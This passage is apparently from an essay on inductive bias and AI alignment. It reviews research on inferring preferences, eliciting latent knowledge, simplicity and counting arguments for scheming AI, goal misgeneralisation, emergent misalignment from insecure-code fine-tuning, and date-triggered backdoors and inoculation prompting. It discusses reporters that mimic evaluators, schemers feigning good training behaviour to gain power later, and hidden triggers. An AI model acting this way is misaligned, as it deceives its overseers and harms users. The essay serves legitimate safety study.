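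The structure that models learn also doesn't show what children are born with. Large models are trained on text written by people, whose innate preferences may have shaped it, and a model could acquire those preferences by imitation.

Because of this imitation, broad pretraining also favours the usual human answer. It will probably teach a model to name objects by shape, which suits the geometry teacher with the red square but not the paint manufacturer.

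## Can simplicity single out the goal or the honest answer that designers intend?

In the earlier experiments, someone could check the answers, such as sums, verb forms or the categories of photographs. Designers also want AI systems to learn things that nobody can label directly, such as what a person wants, or what a system has inferred about events that no human saw. Here the available data may never distinguish the intended rule from others that fit equally well, so the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

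### Five readings of one person

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what people want from what they do. It represents their wants by a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Most methods assume that people choose the action with the highest reward, perhaps with some random errors. But people also make systematic mistakes, so a method has to infer both what they want and how their choices depend on it.

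Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between wants and choices a "planner". A planner takes a reward function and produces a policy, which specifies an action for every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a person if the planner produces that person's policy from that reward function.

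Suppose someone choosing between fruit and cake buys fruit at the shop but eats cake at parties. At least five pairs are compatible with this policy.

| Reading | Reward at the shop: fruit, cake | Reward at a party: fruit, cake | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Take the higher reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Take the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Fruit at the shop and cake at parties, whatever the rewards |
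| Weak-willed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Take the higher reward at the shop, but always cake at parties |
| Weak-willed, reversed | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Take the lower reward at the shop, but always cake at parties |

A helpful machine would act differently under each reading. It would serve cake at parties if the person were fully rational, and hide the cake if they were weak-willed. Under the reversed reading, the person wants cake everywhere and keeps making a mistake at the shop, so the machine would put cake in the shopping basket.

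Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person for longer would not help. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because it can be paired with an indifferent planner, which produces that policy whatever the reward function is.

### Why the strange readings are short

Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor does not eliminate the first three readings, even though they look contrived. They use Kolmogorov complexity to measure the length of each pair.

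Their argument has two steps. First, running a planner on a reward function produces the policy, so a compatible pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Second, a short program can turn the policy into any of the first three readings. For the fully rational one, the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and adds the instruction to take the highest reward. All three readings are therefore at most a small constant longer than the shortest compatible pair. Suppose a person's whole policy takes a million bits to describe, running a planner takes 50 and building any of the three readings takes 100. No compatible pair can then be shorter than 999,950 bits, and each of the three readings takes at most 1,000,100.

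Reversing a sensible reading of someone's behaviour adds even less complexity. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats every reward function R as if it were −R. Applying −p to −R therefore gives the same policy as applying p to R. The reversed description needs only two extra minus signs, so a preference for simplicity cannot reliably distinguish an accurate account of what someone wants from its exact opposite.

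These results establish only near-ties, so a learner that weights each pair by 2^(−length) could still strongly favour the sensible reading if it were even 20 bits shorter than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible reading is much longer, because it has to state exactly how people are irrational. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include such details. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so any particular reading includes judgements that their behaviour does not settle.

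They offer this part as a conjecture, and it is open to a reasonable objection. If brains compute actions from wants, the shortest description of a person's behaviour may do the same, and the sensible reading would then be about as short as the strange ones. A preference for simplicity would no longer clearly favour the strange readings, but it still wouldn't single out the sensible one.

The result also depends on the description language. In a language where the single digit 0 stands for the sensible reading, that reading would be the simplest, just as the shape rule for the red square was the simplest in language B. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that operations like taking the highest reward or changing a sign have short programs.

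### Assumptions that break the tie

Extra assumptions can separate the five readings. If rewards depend on the food and not on the place, the fully rational and anti-rational readings are wrong. If at least some of the person's choices depend on what they want, the indifferent reading is wrong too. That leaves the weak-willed reading and its reverse. Assuming that people usually get what they want doesn't separate these two, because each describes a person who succeeds in one place and fails in the other. Assuming that people choose better when there is no cake in front of them rules out the reverse reading.

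Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a good choice and observation alone cannot establish them. Someone who thinks people reveal their true desires at parties would reject the last one. Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem, because their answers are also part of their behaviour, and taking those answers at face value requires an assumption about when people describe their wants accurately.

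People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions beyond simplicity. A model trained on human writing may acquire these assumptions by imitation, much as it may learn to name objects by shape. The theorem does not rule this out, but human judgements in the training data would then single out the intended goal, and simplicity would at most help the model learn those judgements.

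### What the model represents and what people would believe

A similar ambiguity arises when people ask an AI system questions whose answers they can't check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a computer-controlled vault that protects a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good. One such sequence might replace the diamond with a convincing fake. To predict the video accurately, the model has to represent the swap internally, but the swap isn't visible in the video.

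The designers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, which reads the model's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can provide reliable labels only for cases that humans understand. Two different reporters fit those labels. The direct translator converts what the model represents about the diamond into an answer in human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe. The two reporters disagree when a theft leaves no sign that a human would notice, which is when an honest answer matters most.

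Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, because it can reproduce them. Marty and colleagues' equation, from the section on shortcuts, gives a rough estimate of this advantage. If 1% of the labels are wrong in a way that a model of the evaluators could predict, the direct translator needs about 0.08 extra bits per label. Over 100,000 labels this comes to about 8,100 bits, so the human simulator has the lower total unless it takes at least that many more bits to state than the direct translator does. With a million labels the figure is about 81,000 bits, so the human simulator's advantage grows with more data of this kind.

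### Does a penalty on complexity or computation favour honesty?

If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters fit them perfectly. Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties that might favour the direct translator, and look for a conceivable case in which each one fails. They want a method that works however the model represents the world, so they reject a proposal if they find even one such case.

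A penalty on complexity seems promising because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only has to map each human concept to something in the predictive model. For example, if the predictive model records what is at every position in space, the translator can check whether any position inside the room contains the diamond.

But the length of the translator depends on the predictive model, while the length of the human simulator depends only on people. A model that represents the world as rigid objects may be easy to translate, but one that represents it as atoms or fields needs a longer translation, with no obvious upper limit on its length. Suppose a model of a human evaluator takes ten million bits. A complexity penalty then favours honesty if the translation takes one million bits, and favours the human simulator if it takes a hundred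 million.

Penalising computation has a similar weakness. The direct translator can reuse inferences already made in the predictive model, whereas the human simulator must work out what a human would believe after watching the video. But if the training cases are fairly easy for a human to reason about, simulating that reasoning takes the same amount of computation as the predictive model grows, and looking up a fact in a model with ten trillion variables could eventually take more. Christiano and colleagues think this approach has more promise, because training cases that required very difficult reasoning might give the direct translator a lasting advantage, but they do not know how to construct such a dataset.

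Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, later held a competition for further ideas. The last proposal in this table comes from *ELK prize results*, and the others come from the original report.

| Change to training | Why it might favour the direct translator | How the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise use of late steps in the predictive model's computation | The model works out that a theft occurs before it works out the video | The model may work out what people will believe before it works out what happens |
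| Penalise reporters that work with many predictive models | A translation fits the concepts of only one model | The reporter can check for that model and answer nonsensically with any other |
| Penalise inconsistency between similar cases | A human simulator reports an obvious theft but not a nearly identical hidden one | The reporter can learn to look consistent to the people checking it |
| Reward answers that are hard to predict | Hidden facts make honest answers vary more | The reporter can use the model's internal state as random numbers to choose among stories people would find possible |

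These cases show that no penalty on the list guarantees honesty, but they are not evidence about which reporter ordinary training would produce. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

### An impossibility theorem and its premise

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves a theorem about this problem. It models an environment as a set of variables with causal links between them. A distribution specifies how the variables behave, and developers can train on only some of the possible distributions. An honest agent answers each question with the value it considers most probable, while an evaluation simulator gives the value the evaluator considers most probable. Training rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's best guess.

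The theorem relies on two definitions:

- Training is ambiguous between two goals if, on every training distribution, exactly the same policies are optimal for both.
- A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either.

Suppose that the evaluator makes mistakes only outside the training distributions, and that the strategy is indifferent between all agents that behave optimally in training. Then, by the theorem, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

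For example, suppose an agent judges whether computer code is correct. One goal rewards it for giving the answer that is most probable on its evidence, and another rewards it for agreeing with a human engineer. The engineer's labels are always right in training, so the same policies are optimal for both goals there, which makes training ambiguous between them. An agent that is optimal for the second goal on every distribution is also optimal for the first goal in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. If that agent later receives code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, it will call the code correct.

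A second theorem covers evaluators who do make predictable mistakes in training. Under some technical conditions, every agent that behaves optimally in training with such evaluators is an evaluation simulator. An inductive bias could prevent this only by making the agent accept less reward than it could get.

Friedl and colleagues summarise the first result as showing that no training strategy based only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. That summary is broader than the theorem, which assumes indifference. A learner known to prefer shorter rules is not indifferent between rules of different lengths, so the theorem does not cover its choice between them. Such a learner will become honest if honesty has the shorter description, and will reliably become dishonest if simulating the evaluator does.

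Indifference depends on what the developers know, so they could use a strategy that always produces honest agents and still count as indifferent if they didn't understand its bias. The theorem also gives no probability for the bad outcome. It assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so it leaves out the differences in concepts that could make Christiano and colleagues' direct translator so long. As a way forward, Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which would not be based on behaviour alone because these methods examine a network's internal computation.

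### Agents inside short programs

Christiano has also argued that an ideal preference for short programs could be dangerous. His argument concerns the universal prior, which Solomonoff's predictor uses to weight programs by length. This prior ignores how long a program runs. A very short program could simulate a universe with simple physical laws, and if it ran long enough, that universe might produce intelligent agents.

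These agents might work out that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make decisions. They could then make their program's output match the data so far, and later give a false prediction that serves their ends. The rival program, which describes the real source of the data, has to specify where in our universe the data come from. If the program containing the agents were 20 bits shorter than the rival, it would start with about a million times as much weight.

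Solomonoff's theorem limits this threat. A program that makes a confident false prediction loses nearly all its weight, so the agents could not mislead the predictor often. But the theorem does not rule out a single error at a critical moment. It is also unknown whether the agents' program would be shorter at all, and this may depend on the programming language.

The usual reply is that real learning systems are nothing like this predictor, because simulating a universe takes an enormous amount of computation and a network performs a limited number of steps on each input. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers the argument's relevance to present-day networks extremely unclear. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, point out that nobody can carry out Solomonoff's method. These are good reasons not to apply the argument to networks, but they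 don't settle whether the universal prior would be safe for an ideal learner. Calling a network an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor is therefore not in itself reassuring about its goals.

### Is a schemer's goal simpler?

Carlsmith's report describes a more direct route to the same kind of behaviour. Carlsmith defines a schemer as an AI system that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Such a system must understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the period whose outcomes training rewards, and expect that performing well now will serve that longer-term goal.

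In the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's version of the simplicity argument, which Carlsmith discusses, a system that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to perform well, such as following instructions helpfully and honestly. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because it would do well in training whatever that goal was. If training favours simple goals, it could therefore produce a schemer with the simplest goal in this much larger set.

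In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, part of his report, Carlsmith accepts that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but estimates that this would save only a tiny fraction of a network's weights. Suppose that a network with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million weights, or a millionth of the network. A schemer would save less than this, because it still needs to understand honesty to perform well in training. It could save only on the weights that specify which concept is its goal. If there are 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, 50 bits are enough to specify one. At one weight per bit, the saving is at most a twenty-billionth of the network.

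Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on how training favours simplicity. Carlsmith finds it most plausible that simple goals help by freeing weights for other uses, and freeing 50 weights in a trillion would hardly matter. But under a prior of 2^(−length), a 50-bit advantage gives odds of about a quadrillion to one in favour of the simpler goal. A defender of the simplicity argument could therefore say that Carlsmith has measured the advantage on the wrong scale.

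If training selected so strongly for simple goals, the defender would have to accept the strange prediction that it produces the simplest long-term goal of all, even one unrelated to the training tasks. In Carlsmith's example, a system trained to collect gold coins ends up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. The defender could avoid this prediction by supposing that concepts used often in training are easier to turn into goals. But that would also favour the intended goal, because its concepts are among those used most in training.

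Scheming also requires extra reasoning. In a rough calculation, Carlsmith considers a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If it needs ten of them to conclude that it should do well in training, it uses 0.1% of its computation on scheming. On the most generous estimate, the simplicity advantage amounts to needing 0.0001% fewer weights. Carlsmith's best guess is that the extra computation matters more than the simplicity advantage, but that both effects could be too small to influence training. The comparison also assumes that the network repeats this reasoning for every input, and a system with memory might not need to.

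### Counting goals

The other main argument for expecting schemers is based on counting possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, then we are much more likely to get an X. Here the Xs are goals that lead to scheming, and the Ys are goals that perform well in training without leading to scheming.

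Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. Of all the functions that fit the 992 training problems, the share that get even half of the others right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Yet the trained network does well on new problems.

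Networks can also learn solutions that fit their training data but fail on new cases. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do this. The weights of these networks were often close to those of networks that generalised well. Ordinary training still finds solutions that generalise well, so it does not choose at random from everything that fits the data. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting goals is no more informative than counting functions, and that the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

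Defenders of the counting argument answer that the count should weight each possibility by how likely training is to produce it. Many more parameter settings produce a simple function than a complex one, so a weighted count can favour the correct rule for addition. On this view, the example refutes only the assumption that all possibilities are equally likely.

In the discussion below the essay, one commenter points to a more important difference between the two cases. A network that has learned a wrong rule for addition still has to produce the right answers to the training problems, and listing 992 answers takes about 14,000 bits, much more than a program for addition. A sufficiently capable schemer doesn't need a list because, whatever its final goal, it can work out that it should give the right answers during training. Fitting the data therefore rules out most wrong rules for addition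 but may rule out very few long-term goals.

The same difference weakens a second parody in the essay. Belrose and Pope suggest that if simplicity favours schemers, it should also favour a network that gives one constant answer outside its training set. Such a network would still need to store the 992 answers, so its rule as a whole is not simple.

Belrose and Pope's strongest reply is that defenders of the counting argument need to show that training favours schemers, and have not done so. They think the known biases of networks work against schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks have a separate component that contains a goal. In their view, a network learns many context-dependent habits,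 and a goal is a summary people use to describe the resulting behaviour. If they are right, counting possible goals is a poor way to predict what training produces.

This last point is plausible for systems that mostly imitate their training data. It is less convincing for a system that makes explicit long-term plans, the kind Carlsmith assumes in his report. The preference for stable outputs is also only indirect evidence, because researchers measured it on much simpler functions, and a small change in the input may be a large change in the network's internal representation.

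Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the counting argument is not enough to justify such a low number, since it removes one reason to expect schemers without giving a reason to expect something else. The estimate depends on their claims about the biases of training, which the essay outlines only briefly. Carlsmith's report is more cautious and gives some weight to a looser version of the counting argument, which holds that scheming deserves serious consideration because many goals could lead to it and nobody knows which goals training favours.

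## Which goals and traits do trained systems carry to new situations?

Researchers test which goal a system has learned by training it where two goals call for the same behaviour, then moving it somewhere the goals conflict. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. These experiments are related to the arguments about scheming but use simpler systems, because nobody has yet built the long-term planners those arguments describe.

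### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles on the way.

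The share of coins collected can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it by accident. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The researchers think the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also ran a version of the red-square test. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour instead of shape, as the image classifiers in the first section did.

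More varied training helped agents learn the intended goal. When 2% of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training.

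Langosco and colleagues suggest that an unintended goal may be easier to learn because it uses simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. In another of their mazes, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always worthwhile. When keys were plentiful, the agent still tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests. Keys are not obviously simpler than chests, so their usefulness during training probably mattered more here than simplicity.

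### Searching for levels that separate the goals

Designers can add levels with moved coins only if they suspect that the agent is ignoring the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to find such levels automatically. Standard training maximises average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax regret training adds an adversary that searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, meaning that its average reward is far below the best possible average for that level. The agent then trains on those levels.

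Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, 1% of training levels distinguish the intended goal from an unintended one, and in those levels pursuing the unintended goal earns 0.5 less reward on average than pursuing the intended one. Averaged over all training levels, the difference is only 0.005. A training process that ends within 0.01 of the best possible average reward could therefore produce an agent with the wrong goal. An adversary can select just the levels that distinguish the goals, which raises the average difference to 0.5.

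The paper proves that an agent pursuing the wrong goal can be nearly optimal under standard training if the separating levels are rare enough, but cannot be under minimax regret. An ideal agent that can see the whole level has no regret on any level, so an agent within 0.01 of the minimax optimum loses at most 0.01 on average, however the mixture of levels changes later. The theorems make no assumption about which goal is simpler. They show when the wrong goal is possible, but not how likely a particular network is to learn it.

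The experiments used a maze with cheese usually in the top left corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of the keys and chests. The share of levels that separated the intended goal from the wrong one ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Standard training produced the wrong goal until these levels made up about 1% of the mixture in the dish maze and about 10% in the other two. In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked at 1%. The most advanced method kept a collection of high-regret levels, made edited copies of them, and calculated the best possible reward exactly. It was robust in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

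In practice, a system usually has to estimate the best possible reward, for example from the highest reward the agent has achieved so far. In the keys-and-chests task, this estimate was poor because agents rarely did well by chance in the separating levels. The editing method then did worse than standard training. Regret-based training also failed when the original mixture contained no separating levels, unless the edits could create them.

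Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their method assumes designers can train the agent in the separating levels and that the reward is correct there. The method finds the cases where it matters which goal the agent pursues, but it relies on the reward to specify the intended goal rather than inferring what people want. The diamond vault has no such reward, because nobody can label a hidden theft correctly.

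### From insecure code to general malice

A language model can learn an unintended general trait from narrow training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an unrequested and undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment.

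The training answers fit both a narrow rule, to write insecure code, and a broad one, to behave maliciously. The researchers trained other models on the same code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models did not become broadly malicious in the original tests, so the context of the answers affected what the models learned.

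Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect when they trained models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer. A score carries much less information than a written example, so the researchers suggest that general malice is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

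Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. In the pretraining text, one feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. They propose that pretraining teaches a model many personas, meaning characters with consistent traits, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the personas that would give such answers, along with those personas' other traits.

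### Old names for birds

The broad trait need not be malicious. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 requests for a bird species, each answered with a name used in the 19th century but not today. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century. For example, it gave the number of US states as 38 and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

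| Rule | Old bird names | Answers on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Modern assistant | Very unlikely | Modern |
| 19th-century speaker only when asked about birds | Likely | Modern |
| 19th-century speaker on every subject | Likely | 19th-century |

The data count heavily against the first rule but do not distinguish between the other two. Betley and colleagues describe the choice using Bayes' rule, so the prior must favour the broad rule. They suggest this is because GPT-4.1's training data included many texts by 19th-century speakers and none by people who spoke that way only about birds. They present this as an explanation after the fact, and doubt that a general theory for predicting such results will be easy to find.

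Knowledge from pretraining can reverse the goals a model learned in fine-tuning. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the malevolent goals of that film's robot. No training example mentioned this trigger. The model had connected the fine-tuning data to a character whose goals depend on the date, even though the simplest description of the data would be a benevolent character.

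The result can also depend on chance. Researchers trained models to act like a particular US president when the prompt contained a number giving that president's place in the sequence. Only some random seeds produced models that extended the pattern to presidents left out of training. In those runs, accuracy on the missing presidents rose suddenly, with no matching change in the training error.

### Is the broad solution easier to learn?

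Soligo, Turner, Nanda and colleagues argue that general misalignment is a more efficient and more stable solution than narrow misalignment. A more efficient solution fits the training data equally well with smaller weights, as Varma and colleagues used the term for circuits. Betley and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on malicious medical advice. At the same level of training performance, the narrow solutions had a larger parameter norm (the overall size of the weights) than the general ones.

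*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) used measures of efficiency and stability to show that the general solution is much easier to reach. Its summary does not explain how they measured stability or give the size of either difference, so it supports the stability claim less strongly than the parameter norms support the efficiency claim.

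Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice and varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. None of these schedules produced a model that fitted the data equally well but behaved much better on other subjects. This is consistent with the efficiency account, but it doesn't show that narrow solutions are rare. As the researchers acknowledge, all the runs may have reached the same solution, and they tested the schedules with only one model and one dataset.

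### Changing the prompt during training

If a broad trait spreads because it explains the training answers, giving the model another explanation should limit the spread. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding an instruction to the training examples and removing it after training. In one dataset, every answer to a maths question was in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did both on other subjects too. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

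Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and two other datasets, and the models still learned the narrow tasks. An instruction saying that the model's code often has subtle errors also reduced misalignment from the insecure-code dataset, but a similar one that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that a suitable instruction makes the trait less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's behaviour in general. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models this mathematically and uses measurements taken before fine-tuning to choose promising instructions.

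In another test, Tan and colleagues controlled what a smaller model knew beforehand by teaching it that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish. They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish. Starting the examples with "You are Bob" limited the spread of Spanish about as well as mentioning Spanish directly, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. Earlier training can therefore change which trait a model generalises from the same answers, though not always reliably.

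But these methods may leave the trait in place under certain conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a dataset that leads models to identify as Hitler, and inoculated them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without this instruction, most of the trained models rarely or never identified as Hitler. With it, they did so almost every time. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

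Mixing ordinary helpful conversations with the insecure code had a similar result. The researchers tested the models on general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
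| GPT-4.1, 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

These models had learned to misbehave only when a prompt resembled the insecure-code examples, but their misbehaviour then went far beyond code. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in the models trained on insecure code for legitimate purposes. When test questions came with a similar explanation about preparing a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

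Later studies examine what brings a suppressed trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts were more likely to restore the behaviour when they produced internal activity in the network more like that produced by the inoculated training examples. This similarity predicted the result better than similarity in wording or meaning, though the evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests leaving the instruction off some examples. On average across six set-ups, this preserved more of the wanted trait and let less of the unwanted one through than using the instruction on all examples, but in some set-ups one of the two results got worse.

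### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in one model by fine-tuning it on risky financial advice. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to cure the model, which stayed well behaved even after more training on risky advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. This casts more doubt on the lasting cure than on the original effect. It is also a reason to check answer length in other apparent cures, such as Wang and colleagues' finding that 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misalignment.

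The format of the training data also affects misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice and unusual artistic preferences as code, and rewrote insecure code as advice. With the same content, misalignment was 52.5% lower on average when the examples were in code format. They also measured the distance between each test question and the training data in the original model's internal activity. Closer questions tended to produce more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

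Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the persona account. When they instructed a model to be evil, its answers showed no such relation to distance, so fine-tuning does not have the same effect as switching to an evil character everywhere. This is a good objection to the view that models learn a single, unconditional persona, but a weaker objection to the view, suggested by Dubiński and colleagues, that they learn personas that depend on context.

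There may also be no single broad trait to explain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Most earlier studies had given each model a single score, often based on only eight questions. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. On average, models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions but had become more discriminatory.

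The models also differed greatly in how susceptible they were. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the increase was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral's increase may partly reflect a loss of ability, and Qwen's may be small because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture unchanged. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure variation between random seeds. But models trained on good answers to the same requests showed almost no increase, which is strong evidence that the content of the bad answers matters.

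### Does "simpler" explain these results?

Any trait that a model generalises counts as simple in some language, as Goodman's grue does. Calling a trait "simpler" explains nothing if the word only means that fine-tuning produced it. The parameter norm avoids this circularity because researchers can measure it separately. They can deliberately train a narrow solution and check whether it needs larger weights. If it had needed smaller weights, the efficiency account would have been wrong.

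But a smaller norm is only part of an explanation, because it depends on what the model had learned before fine-tuning. A full description of a 19th-century speaker, including opinions on politics, science and much else, would be far longer than a list of old bird names. The broad trait is easier to learn only for a model that already has a representation of such speakers and can use it after a small change to its weights.

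A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that a pretrained model needs 20 bits to select a 19th-century speaker and another 10 to restrict that speaker to birds. Both rules fit the bird examples equally well, so a prior of 2^(−length) favours the broad rule by about 1,000 to one. If we add 1,000 modern answers on other subjects, and the broad rule needs an extra 0.1 bits to encode each one, it needs 100 extra bits in all. This exceeds the 10 bits it saves, so the restricted rule now has the lower total, by the same reasoning as in the equation for shortcuts.

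This fits Dubiński and colleagues' result that harmless data made misbehaviour conditional instead of removing it. It also fits the CoinRun result that moving the coin in a small share of levels favoured learning the intended goal. In both cases, the added examples count against a rule that would otherwise have been easier to learn.

The calculation does not predict which condition a model will learn. A model trained on poisonous fish recipes mixed with safe recipes for other dishes also gave misaligned answers to some questions about fishing trips and the maritime industry. The narrower condition "only in recipes for fish" would have fitted the data equally well. Researchers would have to know how the model groups subjects internally to predict the wider one. Li and colleagues' distances capture some of this grouping before fine-tuning begins, but they predict where misbehaviour will appear,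 not which trait the model will acquire.

The experiment with Alice and Bob suggests a stronger test. Researchers could pretrain two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary text and the other on text that includes many people who use old-fashioned language only when discussing birds. They could then measure how simple each rule is for each model, predict which rule each model would generalise, and test the predictions by fine-tuning both models on the same 208 bird names.
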